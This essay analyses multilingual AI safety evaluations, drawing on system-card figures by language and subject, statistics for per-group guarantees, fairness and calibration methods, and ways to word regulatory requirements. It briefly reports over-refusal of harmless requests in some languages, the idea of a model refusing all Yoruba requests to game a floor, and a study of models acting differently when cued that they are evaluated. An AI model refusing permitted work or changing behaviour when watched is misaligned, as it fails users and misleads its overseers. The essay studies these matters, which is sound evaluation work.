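In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model's overall harmless response rate was 97.84%. The card also gives the rate for each of the seven languages tested, along with results for earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.6:

| Language | Mythos Preview: harmless responses | Opus 4.6: harmless responses | Opus 4.6: over-refusal |
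|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.64% | 98.37% | 0.39% |
| Arabic | 97.90% | 99.71% | 1.09% |
| Chinese | 97.53% | 99.36% | 0.57% |
| French | 97.78% | 99.16% | 0.61% |
| Korean | 98.01% | 99.51% | 0.81% |
| Russian | 97.97% | 99.20% | 0.40% |
| Hindi | 98.06% | 99.59% | 1.11% |

For Mythos Preview, the best and worst languages are only about half a point apart, and Anthropic reasonably calls the differences minimal.

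Opus 4.6 failed on 1.63% of harmful requests in English but only 0.29% in Arabic. It also refused harmless requests nearly three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English. It seems to have been more cautious in those languages, which made it safer but less useful. The two overall figures, 99.27% and 0.71%, don't show these differences.

Mythos Preview's main weakness was illegal and controlled substances, where it failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Its overall failure rate was only 2.16%, so this subject can't have had more than about 8.6% of the weight (2.16 / 25), because a larger share would by itself have pushed the overall rate above 2.16%. If it had one sixteenth of the weight, it accounted for at least 72% of all failures.

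A second test in the same card also shows how much the choice of subjects affects the score. Mythos Preview scored 99.14% on English prompts that Anthropic designed to be harder, which is better than its score on the standard set, but the harder set had no prompts about illegal substances.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and the missing breakdown

Anthropic's cards from June, July and September 2026 use the same seven languages but give only one overall rate for this test. The September card gives a rate of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 when other companies' software calls it without a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation). The rate was 99.53% on Anthropic's own chat site, which supplies one. The model failed about 11 times as often in the first setting, so a company that builds on the model without a system prompt shouldn't rely on the chat site's figure.

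Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points lower than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. It doesn't give the rate for illegal substances alongside this explanation, but the size of the drop can be estimated. If the 16 policy areas have equal weight, a drop of *d* points in one area lowers the overall rate by *d* / 16. Most of the shortfall means more than 0.835 points, so *d* for illegal substances is more than 13 points. The actual drop depends on how the areas are weighted, which can't be determined from the overall rate.

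The later cards break out some sensitive subjects. In July, Anthropic reported how often Opus 5 responded harmlessly to single requests about child safety (100%), suicide and self-harm (99.28%) and disordered eating (96.89%). It also tested longer conversations, in which a simulated user develops a subject over several turns. In those about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 69% of conversations without a system prompt and 90% of those on the chat site. The conversations have a different grading standard, so 69% and 99.28% aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader who saw only the single-request results would have little reason to expect the lower figure.

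These rates for single requests all combine the seven languages. The seven don't include languages such as Yoruba, Swahili or Khmer, where other researchers found some of the largest safety gaps. The small differences in the April card therefore show that Mythos Preview was about equally safe in seven widely used languages, but they are weak evidence about other languages.

### One average for 42 languages

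Anthropic tests accuracy in low-resource languages with Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions that covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. In the September card, Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's result as a single average of 94.0%.

If all languages have equal weight, their scores add up to 42 × 94, or 3,948 points. Suppose 41 of them scored 95%. Together they would account for 3,895 points, which leaves 53 for the last one:

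lowest score = (42 × 94) − (41 × 95) = 53%

This is arithmetic and not a finding. Nothing in the card suggests that Fable 5.1 scored 53% in any language. The same average allows many other patterns:

| Languages in the stronger group | Their score | Average score of the remaining languages |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 94.5% | 73.5% |
| 41 | 95% | 53% |
| 40 | 95% | 74% |
| 37 | 95% | 86.6% |

The last row is perhaps the most realistic, because a model that struggles in one low-resource language usually struggles in several. A gap of about 8 points would matter to people who speak those five languages, but readers can't tell from an average of 94.0% whether the gap exists.

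The same problem affects comparisons over time. Fable 5.1's average across the 42 languages is 0.4 points higher than Fable 5's. Each language may have gained 0.4 points, or 41 may have gained 0.5 points while one lost 3.7.

The card also reports an average of 93.0% on MILU, a test in English and ten Indian languages. In July, Anthropic had used a third test, INCLUDE, which has questions from regional exams in 44 languages, but the September card reports only the other two. So the results by language in the April card cover languages where large gaps are less likely, while the accuracy test that includes Yoruba and Igbo is reported only as an average.

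### One model with two safety scores

An overall rate can also change when the model doesn't. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview gave harmless responses 95.86% of the time on the standard test of harmful requests, down from 97.84% in April. The failure rate had nearly doubled, from 2.16% to 4.14%.

Two changes to the test probably explain the drop. In April, the overall rate averaged responses with and without thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request before answering. By June, Anthropic counted only this model's responses with thinking mode on. Its April rate in that mode was 97.35%, so this change accounts for about 0.5 of the 2 percentage points. Anthropic had also replaced its prompts about violence with new ones that focus on planning and logistics, such as choosing weapons and avoiding detection. The new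 prompts presumably account for much of the rest.

Both changes are defensible, and Anthropic disclosed them. But the difference between the April figure for Mythos Preview and the September figure for Fable 5.1 would partly reflect changes in the test. Separate rates for each policy area would help, because the areas with unchanged prompts would remain comparable.

### Reasons to publish an average, and how good they are

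Developers may prefer one number for several reasons, the simplest of which is brevity. A single rate fits in a launch announcement, and few readers want 112 of them. That is a good reason to put an average in the summary, but a weak reason to leave the details out of the full report. The September card is 212 pages long and lists the websites that Anthropic blocked during one exam, so it has room for a table of seven languages.

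Noise is a more serious objection. If the responses divide equally among *k* groups with similar failure rates, the margin of error for each group is about √*k* times the overall margin. These are rough estimates on that assumption, using the same 16 areas for both cards:

| Rate reported for | Number of groups | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1 | ±0.12 points | ±0.73 points |
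| Each language | 7 | ±0.3 | ±1.9 |
| Each policy area | 16 | ±0.5 | ±2.9 |
| Each area in each language | 112 | ±1.3 | ±7.7 |

With margins of nearly 8 points, many of the 112 cells for Fable 5.1 would look alarming or excellent by chance. Results for the 16 areas would still be worth reporting, because a drop of 13 points in one of them would stand out. A developer can reduce the noise by collecting more responses. The overall margin for Opus 5 in July was only ±0.16 points, which implies about ±1.7 for each cell. Noisy results are still usable if the developer prints the margins beside them, which the April card didn't do for its results by language.

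A table of weak spots would also save attackers some effort, but academic papers already name several weak languages, and Anthropic has publicly identified illegal substances as a weak area. The company ran these tests without some of the safeguards in its finished products, so a weak result doesn't necessarily mean the product is equally vulnerable. The case for withholding results is stronger for rare and extreme harms. Showing in which language a model is most willing to discuss biological weapons could do real damage, and a developer would have good reason to keep that result private until it had fixed the problem.

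Readers can also draw bad comparisons from separate scores. Anthropic warns readers not to compare risk areas in its tests of longer conversations, because the grading rules and difficulty differ. The same caution may apply to tests of single requests. If the prompts about drugs are subtler than those about child abuse, a lower score for drugs doesn't prove that the model is worse at that subject. But averaging the areas doesn't remove these differences, and it hides them from readers.

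Companies also have a self-interested reason not to publish breakdowns. If a company publishes a failure rate above 25% for drugs, critics can quote that number, while a rival that publishes only an average of 98% gives them nothing similar to quote. As long as publishing a breakdown is optional, the more open company can look worse even if its model is safer.

A breakdown is useful mainly because readers can apply their own weights. A company that runs a help line in Arabic and Hindi could see from the April card that Opus 4.6 would refuse about 1.1% of harmless requests like those in the test, rather than the overall 0.71%. It could not make the same calculation for Fable 5.1 from the September card.

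## The mathematics of guarantees over many groups

The number of prompts behind each score in a table limits how reliable that score is. A regulator who wants evidence that a model rarely fails in any cell needs enough prompts in every cell, and anyone can calculate the total in advance.

### Prompts per cell

Suppose a model responds unsafely to a share *p* of the requests in a cell. If the requests are independent, the chance that *n* of them produce no unsafe response is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support the claim that the rate is under 1% with 95% confidence, *n* must be so large that a model with a rate of exactly 1% would get a clean result at most 5% of the time:

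0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 prompts without a failure. Kaur (2026) gets the same number in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and calculates that the test would need 2,995 prompts for a failure rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

Anthropic's test of harmful requests has 112 cells, so putting 299 prompts in each requires 33,488 prompts. Every further way of dividing the inputs multiplies that total. Adding three dialects per language and four groups of users would raise it to 401,856 prompts across 1,344 cells.

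Even these totals are optimistic. Test writers often produce prompts in families that share a template, and a model that handles one member will probably handle the others. As a rough guide, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 prompts carry about as much information as 157 independent ones. Similarly, a hundred messages count as only one trial if the tester adapts each one to the previous reply.

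If an LLM judge misses half of all unsafe responses, roughly as the government institutes' judge did for one model in Japanese, a test of 299 prompts with no responses flagged shows only that the true unsafe rate is under 2%. Showing that the rate is under 1% would take 598 prompts with none flagged.

A rule that allows no failures also makes it very hard for good models to pass. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 0.1% in every cell, a tenth of what the claim allows. It would produce about 33 failures in 33,488 prompts, so it would almost never pass all 112 cells. Allowing up to four failures per cell while keeping the same confidence takes 913 prompts per cell, or 102,256 in total. The model would then pass all 112 cells about three times in four.

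All of this applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Real attackers may write more like the test prompts than ordinary users do, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

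### Correcting for many comparisons

A cell with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 299 prompts. If all 112 cells had that rate, five or six on average would show none by chance. In that case, a developer who listed every cell with no failures as having a failure rate below 1% would almost certainly be making at least one false claim.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of claims:

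*n* ≥ log(0.05 / 112) / log 0.99 = 767.6

Each of the 112 cells now needs 768 prompts, and the total rises to 86,016. With 1,344 cells, each needs 1,015 prompts, for a total of about 1.36 million. The correction grows slowly, since twelve times as many cells need only about a third more prompts each. Most of the increase in the total comes from the larger number of cells.

A regulator may not need the correction. If a model passes only when all 112 cells look clean, a model with one bad cell can pass only if that cell looks clean. With 299 prompts per cell, this happens at most 5% of the time, so that number is enough for a pass-or-fail decision. The correction matters when some cells pass and others fail, and readers rely on the whole list of cells that passed. It adds more than 50,000 prompts across the 112 cells.

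Comparing many languages also requires many tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tests whether cues about being evaluated change how often models refuse requests in Indic languages. It ran 24 tests on harmful prompts and 24 on harmless ones, and used the Holm correction, which applies the full Bonferroni penalty only to the smallest p-value and gradually relaxes it for the rest.

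The Bonferroni correction is valid however the groups are related, but it can give looser error bounds than necessary when they overlap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead resamples the test data repeatedly to find bounds that hold for all the chosen groups at once. The version of this method that gives useful bounds for small groups gives looser ones for the largest groups.

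### The group of all errors

No correction can extend a guarantee to every possible group. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 10,000 test prompts. Those 200 prompts form a group with a failure rate of 100%. Adding any 200 of the other prompts makes a group of 400 with a failure rate of 50%, and there are astronomically many such groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) points out that any imperfect classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, is unfair to the people it misclassifies if the group can be defined afterwards.

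Because language models answer partly at random, such a group can appear in one test by chance. If every request had the same 2% chance of an unsafe response, running the 200 failed prompts again would produce only about four failures. But the studies of languages and subjects show that failures cluster, so some groups really are worse, and an evaluator has to distinguish them from groups that failed by chance.

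In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) limit their guarantee to groups that are not too small and that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from the available data. They illustrate the reason for the second condition with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast was too high for the two dry days, but nothing distinguished them in advance, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

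A guarantee can cover requests in Yoruba, because software can recognise the language, but it may not be able to cover English requests from people whose first language is Yoruba, because the text often doesn't reveal this. Restricting the class of groups makes a guarantee possible, but often leaves out the people whose membership is hardest to observe.

### Subgroup fairness

One way to restrict the class is to start with a few attributes and protect every combination of them. A requirement on each attribute separately isn't enough, as these invented harmless response rates show:

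| | Medicine | Law | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Swahili | 81% | 99% | 90% |
| Both languages | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model meets a floor of 85% for each language and each subject, but falls below it in two of the four combinations of language and subject. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it. Their example is a classifier that approves only black men and white women, and so approves half of each race and half of each sex.

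They define subgroup fairness by a condition on every group *g* in a chosen class:

(share of the population in *g*) × |rate in *g* − overall rate| ≤ γ

Their rates are how often a classifier approves people, either overall or among those it should reject, but the formula applies equally to unsafe responses. The first factor lets a developer neglect small groups. In the invented four-language example at the start, Yoruba has 1% of the traffic and a failure rate of 40%, compared with 2% overall. The product is 0.01 × 0.38 = 0.0038, so the model satisfies the condition with γ = 0.01. No group with 1% of the traffic can violate it, whatever its failure rate. The condition limits how much each group contributes to the total harm, which is much weaker than a floor for each group.

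With *d* yes-or-no attributes there are 2^*d* groups, yet Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed grows only in proportion to *d*. This seems to conflict with the earlier totals, where twelve times as many cells needed more than twelve times as many prompts. The difference is that overlapping groups share data. A medical question in Swahili counts towards the groups for Swahili, for medicine and for their combination. For a failure rate under 1% in every group, the total is roughly

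log(number of groups / 0.05) / (0.01 × share of the smallest group)

where log is the natural logarithm. For 112 equal cells that don't overlap, this gives about 86,000 prompts, as before. For a million overlapping groups that each contain at least 1% of the prompts, it gives only about 168,000. If the smallest group has 0.01% of the prompts, though, the total is 16.8 million. Small groups are therefore much more expensive than numerous ones, unless the evaluator can collect extra prompts for them specifically.

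The worst group can be hard to find even with enough data. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a violation is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts outcomes a little better than guessing even when no available rule predicts them perfectly. The two problems are closely related because membership of a group where failures concentrate helps to predict failure. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can always find a violation in a reasonable time, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes.

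This result concerns the worst case, and the team's practical search method did well on a real crime dataset with groups defined by 18 protected attributes. But a regulator would want to know that there are no violations, and the method's failure to find one doesn't prove that.

The method also assumes that the attributes are already columns in a table, but an evaluator of chat messages would have to infer most of them from the text.

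### Training for the worst group

A developer can also train a model to do well in its worst group rather than on average. Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimization, instead reduces

max over *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

This also protects against changes in traffic between the listed groups, because no weighted average can be worse than the worst group in it.

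Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested distributionally robust training on three tasks where an ordinary model can take a misleading shortcut. The first was telling waterbirds from landbirds when only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land. The second was recognising blond hair when few of the blond people were men. The third was judging whether one sentence contradicts another when words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

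| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group improved by 12 to 47 percentage points, while the average fell by 1 to 4. However, the right-hand results also depended on stopping training early. When the researchers trained to the usual end point, the worst-group method made no difference on hair colour and hardly any on sentence pairs. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, including those in the worst group, so there is almost no loss left to reduce, and the failures appear only on new examples.

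Language models need guarantees of this kind. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the average success rate of attacks on Qwen-3-8B from 21.7% to 17.1% on MultiJail. But the rate rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese and stayed at about 95% in Swahili. The Swahili figure is so far above the others that a grading problem may explain part of it.

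Recent work applies worst-group training to language models, though with other kinds of groups. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026), the groups are sources of training data, and the worst source changes as the model improves, so the method has to track it. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by how difficult they currently are for the model. Software can calculate this difficulty during training, without the labels that someone would have to supply for dialect or education.

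The method of Sagawa and colleagues requires a group label for every training example, and its guarantee covers only the labelled groups. For open-ended text, it also needs a reliable score for each response. If the reward model is no better than guessing in low-resource languages, as the review by Lucas and colleagues reports, worst-group training would concentrate on those languages, where the scores are mostly noise.

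### Multicalibration

If a developer can't make a model equally reliable for everyone, it may still be able to predict accurately when the model will fail. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 80% of the responses it rates as 80% likely to be correct are in fact correct. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor multicalibrated if this holds within every group in a chosen class. For each group *S* and each predicted value *v*,

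|*v* − average true probability among members of *S* with prediction *v*| ≤ α

apart from a small fraction of each group. The groups may overlap, and they don't have to involve sensitive attributes.

Let |*C*| be the number of groups and γ the smallest share of the population that any of them contains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples needed is at most proportional to

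log |*C*| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Going from 100 groups to 10,000 doubles this number. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the permitted error α multiplies it by 45. Computing time is a bigger obstacle to using many groups, because it grows in proportion to |*C*|. The researchers show that, in general, no algorithm can avoid a steep increase.

Later work suggests that less data is needed. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error as an average over predicted values. Halving that error takes about eight times as many examples when the number of groups grows with the required precision, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an upper bound on the examples needed that again depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm.

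Multicalibration doesn't make the underlying model safer. If a model fails on 40% of requests in Yoruba, a perfectly multicalibrated predictor will give those requests an average risk of 40%. This helps a developer decide when to add a warning or withhold an answer, but Yoruba speakers still get worse service.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, apply the idea to factual errors and unsafe responses. They started with a predictor calibrated separately for each topic. For a set of Qwen3-8B's answers to computer security questions, the predictor's average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The predictor was overconfident in the first group and underconfident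 in the second, and these errors cancelled out within the topic. The percentages imply groups of only 34 and 53 answers, but a gap of 40 points is too large to attribute to chance.

Fedorova and colleagues then added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. On four benchmarks, this reduced the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. The improvement isn't guaranteed in theory, since adding groups can make a predictor worse.

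Multicalibration already works at scale outside language models. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a production version that improved one standard measure of prediction error for 88.7% of more than 120 models on a company's internal platform. It also says that industry has made little use of multicalibration partly because the groups are hard to define.

For open-ended text, the main obstacle is getting labelled data. People must label a representative sample of responses as correct or incorrect, or safe or unsafe, and Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor fitted to trivia questions may not work on politics. A multicalibrated predictor for Yoruba would need many Yoruba responses and people who can judge them. The labels are also binary, which suits multiple-choice answers better than advice that is correct but leaves out a deadline.

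### Estimates that borrow strength between cells

When some cells have very few examples, an evaluator can use results from related cells to improve the estimates. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example with 5,000 patients in the test data. Of these, 2,689 are women and 620 are women over 80, but only 6 are Hispanic women over 80, so a separate score for those six would be almost meaningless.

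The simplest way to borrow strength, which Herlihy and colleagues use as a comparison, pulls each cell's rate towards the overall rate:

estimate = overall rate + *k* × (cell's rate − overall rate)

*k* = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the true rates across cells, and the noise is the standard deviation from sampling in this cell. Suppose 5% of responses are unsafe overall, the spread is 5 points and a cell has 3 unsafe responses out of 10. The noise is about 6.9 points, so *k* is 0.34 and the estimate is 13.6%, well below the 30% observed. With 30 unsafe responses out of 100, *k* is 0.84 and the estimate is 26%.

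Herlihy and colleagues' method fits one regression to all the cells, with terms for each attribute and each combination of attributes. A penalty keeps a term close to zero unless the data clearly support it. For a hospital model that predicts readmissions, the method estimated rates in small groups much more accurately than scoring each group separately did. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A 20% reduction is useful, but it is equivalent to only about 56% more data, so the method can't make up for having only six patients in a group.

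The regression can also test whether a model's weaknesses add up or compound. If a model is weak in Swahili and in medicine, its score on medical questions in Swahili may be what those two weaknesses predict together, or it may be worse. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in how often the hospital model missed patients at risk, but they concluded that the sample was too small to tell, rather than treating the result as evidence that the groups were equal.

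Researchers already pool results for language models in similar ways. Uppadhyay and colleagues used such a method for their 63 languages partly because many combinations of language and benchmark had only one result. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates reliability in subdomains that share information within a larger domain. Its method assumes that every question in a subdomain is equally likely to be answered correctly, an acknowledged approximation. Open-ended requests in one subdomain can vary enormously in difficulty.

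Pooling makes estimates more accurate overall but biases some individual cells. That bias is dangerous when every cell must meet a floor, because it is largest in small, unusual cells. If the invented cell's true failure rate is 30%, its pooled estimate of 13.6% would still pass a limit of 15%. An evaluator can use pooled estimates to choose which cells to test more thoroughly, but should base the final decision on data from the cell itself.

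### Groups that nobody has listed

So far, someone has always supplied the groups or the attributes that define them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe what happens when the labels omit an important group. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model was worse at finding the untreated patients, who were the ones in danger. The overall figure stayed high because about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain.

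A radiologist discovered the problem by looking through the model's errors. This method doesn't require a list of groups, but the reviewer has to notice a pattern, and a rare group may produce too few errors to notice. Experts can instead list the important groups beforehand and label the test data by group. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures, they found that a model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures. Such a list can omit groups the experts don't know about, and new treatments or diseases can make it outdated.

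Software can also search for groups by clustering similar examples and comparing the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, a simple method found a cluster with many errors and another with few. In the first, 17% of patients had drains, compared with 84% in the second. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method found no meaningful division.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) developed this approach further in *Domino*. Their method converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, using a system that can also embed text. It looks for regions of similar inputs where the model makes similar errors, then finds a phrase that describes each region. The researchers tested it on 1,235 cases they had created, in which they knew which group a model failed on. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The inputs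 were photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity rather than text.

Clustering can find only differences that the embedding preserves. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore variation that doesn't matter for their task, so clustering may miss a group defined by such variation. Languages could pose a similar problem. Many multilingual embeddings are designed to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same numbers. A Yoruba request would then sit next to its English version, and a gap between the languages would be hard to see.

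Other recent methods need more human input. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes failing groups using concepts that people understand, but someone has to supply those concepts, so the problem of an incomplete list returns. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a person judges whether errors chosen by software belong to the same group. For several groups in a test of detecting toxic comments, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the group labels. But people had defined those groups in advance, and the task was classification.

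Free text is harder to handle because it has no fixed set of possible answers. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that earlier methods dealt mostly with images and a few narrow text tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. It instead looks for kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing tests for software built on language models, also describes an earlier method that works only for classification and for models that don't generate text.

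A search through many possible groups will also find some that look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces a check for this called JANUS. For each yes-or-no property on a fixed list, such as whether a question is long, JANUS compares error rates on questions with and without the property. It then randomly shuffles which questions have the property to see how large a difference arises by chance, and tests the patterns that pass this check again on separate questions.

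JANUS was tested on Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 160 questions about linked tables, the model's error rate was 65% on those that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them closely related to it. It confirmed no patterns in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

That result doesn't show that the model performed evenly on those benchmarks. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time, and a difference had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. It would therefore usually miss a gap like the 16 points between English and Spanish in ISD's election audit. Repantis and colleagues also found that a standard alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, reported fewer false patterns when no real differences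 existed, so an auditor who wants such a check would benefit more from adding questions than from using a new method.

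## Ways to write a requirement when the list of groups cannot be completed

A requirement on a general-purpose model has to state which inputs it covers, but nobody can list them all. Combining 7,000 languages with the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's test would give 112,000 combinations, or about 33 million prompts at 299 prompts each. Messages that mix two languages add about 24 million possible language pairs, and dialects and kinds of user would add more. The requirement therefore needs wording that still protects people when evaluators have tested only a small part of the list.

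There are at least six ways to write a requirement when the list of groups cannot be completed. The table applies each one, with invented thresholds, to the model in the invented four-language example. That model responded harmlessly to 99% of harmful requests in English, 98% in Spanish, 90% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba.

| Form of requirement | Invented threshold | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
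| Average over a published mix of inputs | 97% | Yes, with 98.0% on the original traffic |
| Floor in every listed stratum | 80% | No, because of Yoruba |
| Limit on the gap to English | 10 points | No, because Yoruba is 39 points behind |
| Tiers of coverage | 97% for English and Spanish, 85% for Swahili, 50% for Yoruba | Yes |
| Declared languages only | 80% in English and Spanish | Yes |
| Duty to search and repair | Repair any failing group within six months of finding it | It depends on what the developer does next |

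### An average over a published mix

A regulator could publish a mix of inputs and require a minimum average score on it. If the mix resembles real traffic, the average tracks the total number of unsafe responses, and measuring it takes far fewer prompts than scoring each group separately. Publishing the mix also lets anyone see whose requests get little weight. This form is the closest to developers' current reports, although those don't always state their weights.

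An average protects a group only in proportion to its weight. If the model is perfect everywhere else, the lowest score that a group can have while the model still passes is

lowest score = 100% − (100% − required average) / weight

A model that meets a required average of 97% must score at least 80% in any language with 15% of the weight. It can score zero in a language with 3% or less, so the requirement doesn't protect Yoruba, which has 1%. The weights add up to 100%, so at most six languages can have 15% each, and the requirement can't guarantee 80% in a seventh.

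The mix also goes out of date. On the example's second traffic mix, where Yoruba makes up 10%, the model averages 94.4% and fails. If the regulator updates the mix, a developer can fall out of compliance without changing anything. If it doesn't, the average no longer reflects real use.

### A floor in every listed stratum

A floor, or minimum score for each group, prevents good results in English from making up for bad ones in Yoruba. If a model passes, a Yoruba speaker also knows that it met the minimum in Yoruba, which an average wouldn't show.

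A developer can meet a safety requirement without improving the model. It can persuade the regulator to score Yoruba and Swahili together, or it can have the model refuse every request in Yoruba. A minimum safety score for a group therefore needs a limit on over-refusal in that same group.

A single floor that suits every language is also hard to find. Suppose the floor is 80% and the developer improves Yoruba enough to meet it. English could then drop from 99% to 80% without breaking the rule, adding 1,330 unsafe responses per 10,000 harmful requests on the original traffic. A floor of 97% would prevent that drop, but Swahili would fail it too. Combining a modest floor with a minimum average avoids most of this problem.

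The floor has a more basic weakness, which is that it covers only the groups on the list. If Igala is not listed, a model can fail every request in Igala and still pass.

### A limit on the gap to English

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it essential that AI systems "work equally well across languages". They work for civil society groups and universities in the United States, Europe and India. They don't propose a numerical standard, but the most direct way to turn their aim into a rule is to limit how far performance in other languages can fall below performance in English.

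Such a limit spares the regulator from deciding beforehand what counts as a good score on a set of prompts, because a hard set lowers the scores in every language. The limit also tightens over time, because when a developer improves the scores in English, it has to improve the other languages too.

Unfortunately, a developer can also meet it by making English worse:

| Language | Original score | Gap to English | Score with worse English | Gap to English |
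|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | – | 70% | – |
| Spanish | 98% | 1 point | 98% | −28 points |
| Swahili | 90% | 9 points | 90% | −20 points |
| Yoruba | 60% | 39 points | 60% | 10 points |

The second version meets a limit of 10 points, even though no Yoruba speaker is better off and unsafe responses rise from 200 to 2,230 per 10,000 harmful requests. No sensible developer would do this on purpose, but a team choosing between two updates might pick the one that performs slightly worse in English because it narrows the gap. A second rule, that no language may score lower than in the previous version, would prevent that.

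Models also don't always do best in English. In the government institutes' joint test, for instance, they did worse on privacy prompts in English than in some other languages, and a limit measured from English would not have covered that gap. The regulator could instead compare each language with the one in which the model does best.

A limit in points can also be too lenient when scores are near the top of the scale. Swahili passes with a gap of 9 points, even though the model fails ten times as often in Swahili as in English.

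### Tiers of coverage

The most detailed proposal for tiers comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are large AI developers. Its brief, dated 7 July 2026, is about testing whether models help people to carry out serious cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Since no evaluation programme can cover 7,000 languages in full depth, the Forum suggests three tiers:

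| Tier | Languages | What the tier would provide |
|---|---|---|
| First | High-priority languages | Full capability |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic capability |
| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted investment in research |

The Forum would choose high-priority languages by number of speakers, presence of people likely to misuse a model, diversity of language families and scripts, and available resources. For coverage in general, it also lists as factors low-resource status, regional threat activity and the likelihood that attackers will exploit weaker safeguards.

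These criteria can conflict. Yoruba has many speakers and several studies found weak safeguards in it, which are reasons to put it in a high tier, but its shortage of test data is a reason to put it in a low one. The brief doesn't say how to weigh the criteria, define "full" and "basic", set any scores or assign languages to tiers. In the invented example, the model passes because Yoruba is in a tier with a floor of 50%. If Yoruba were in the same tier as Swahili, it would need 85% and the model would fail. A developer that assigns its own tiers can put every language in which its model does poorly in the lowest one.

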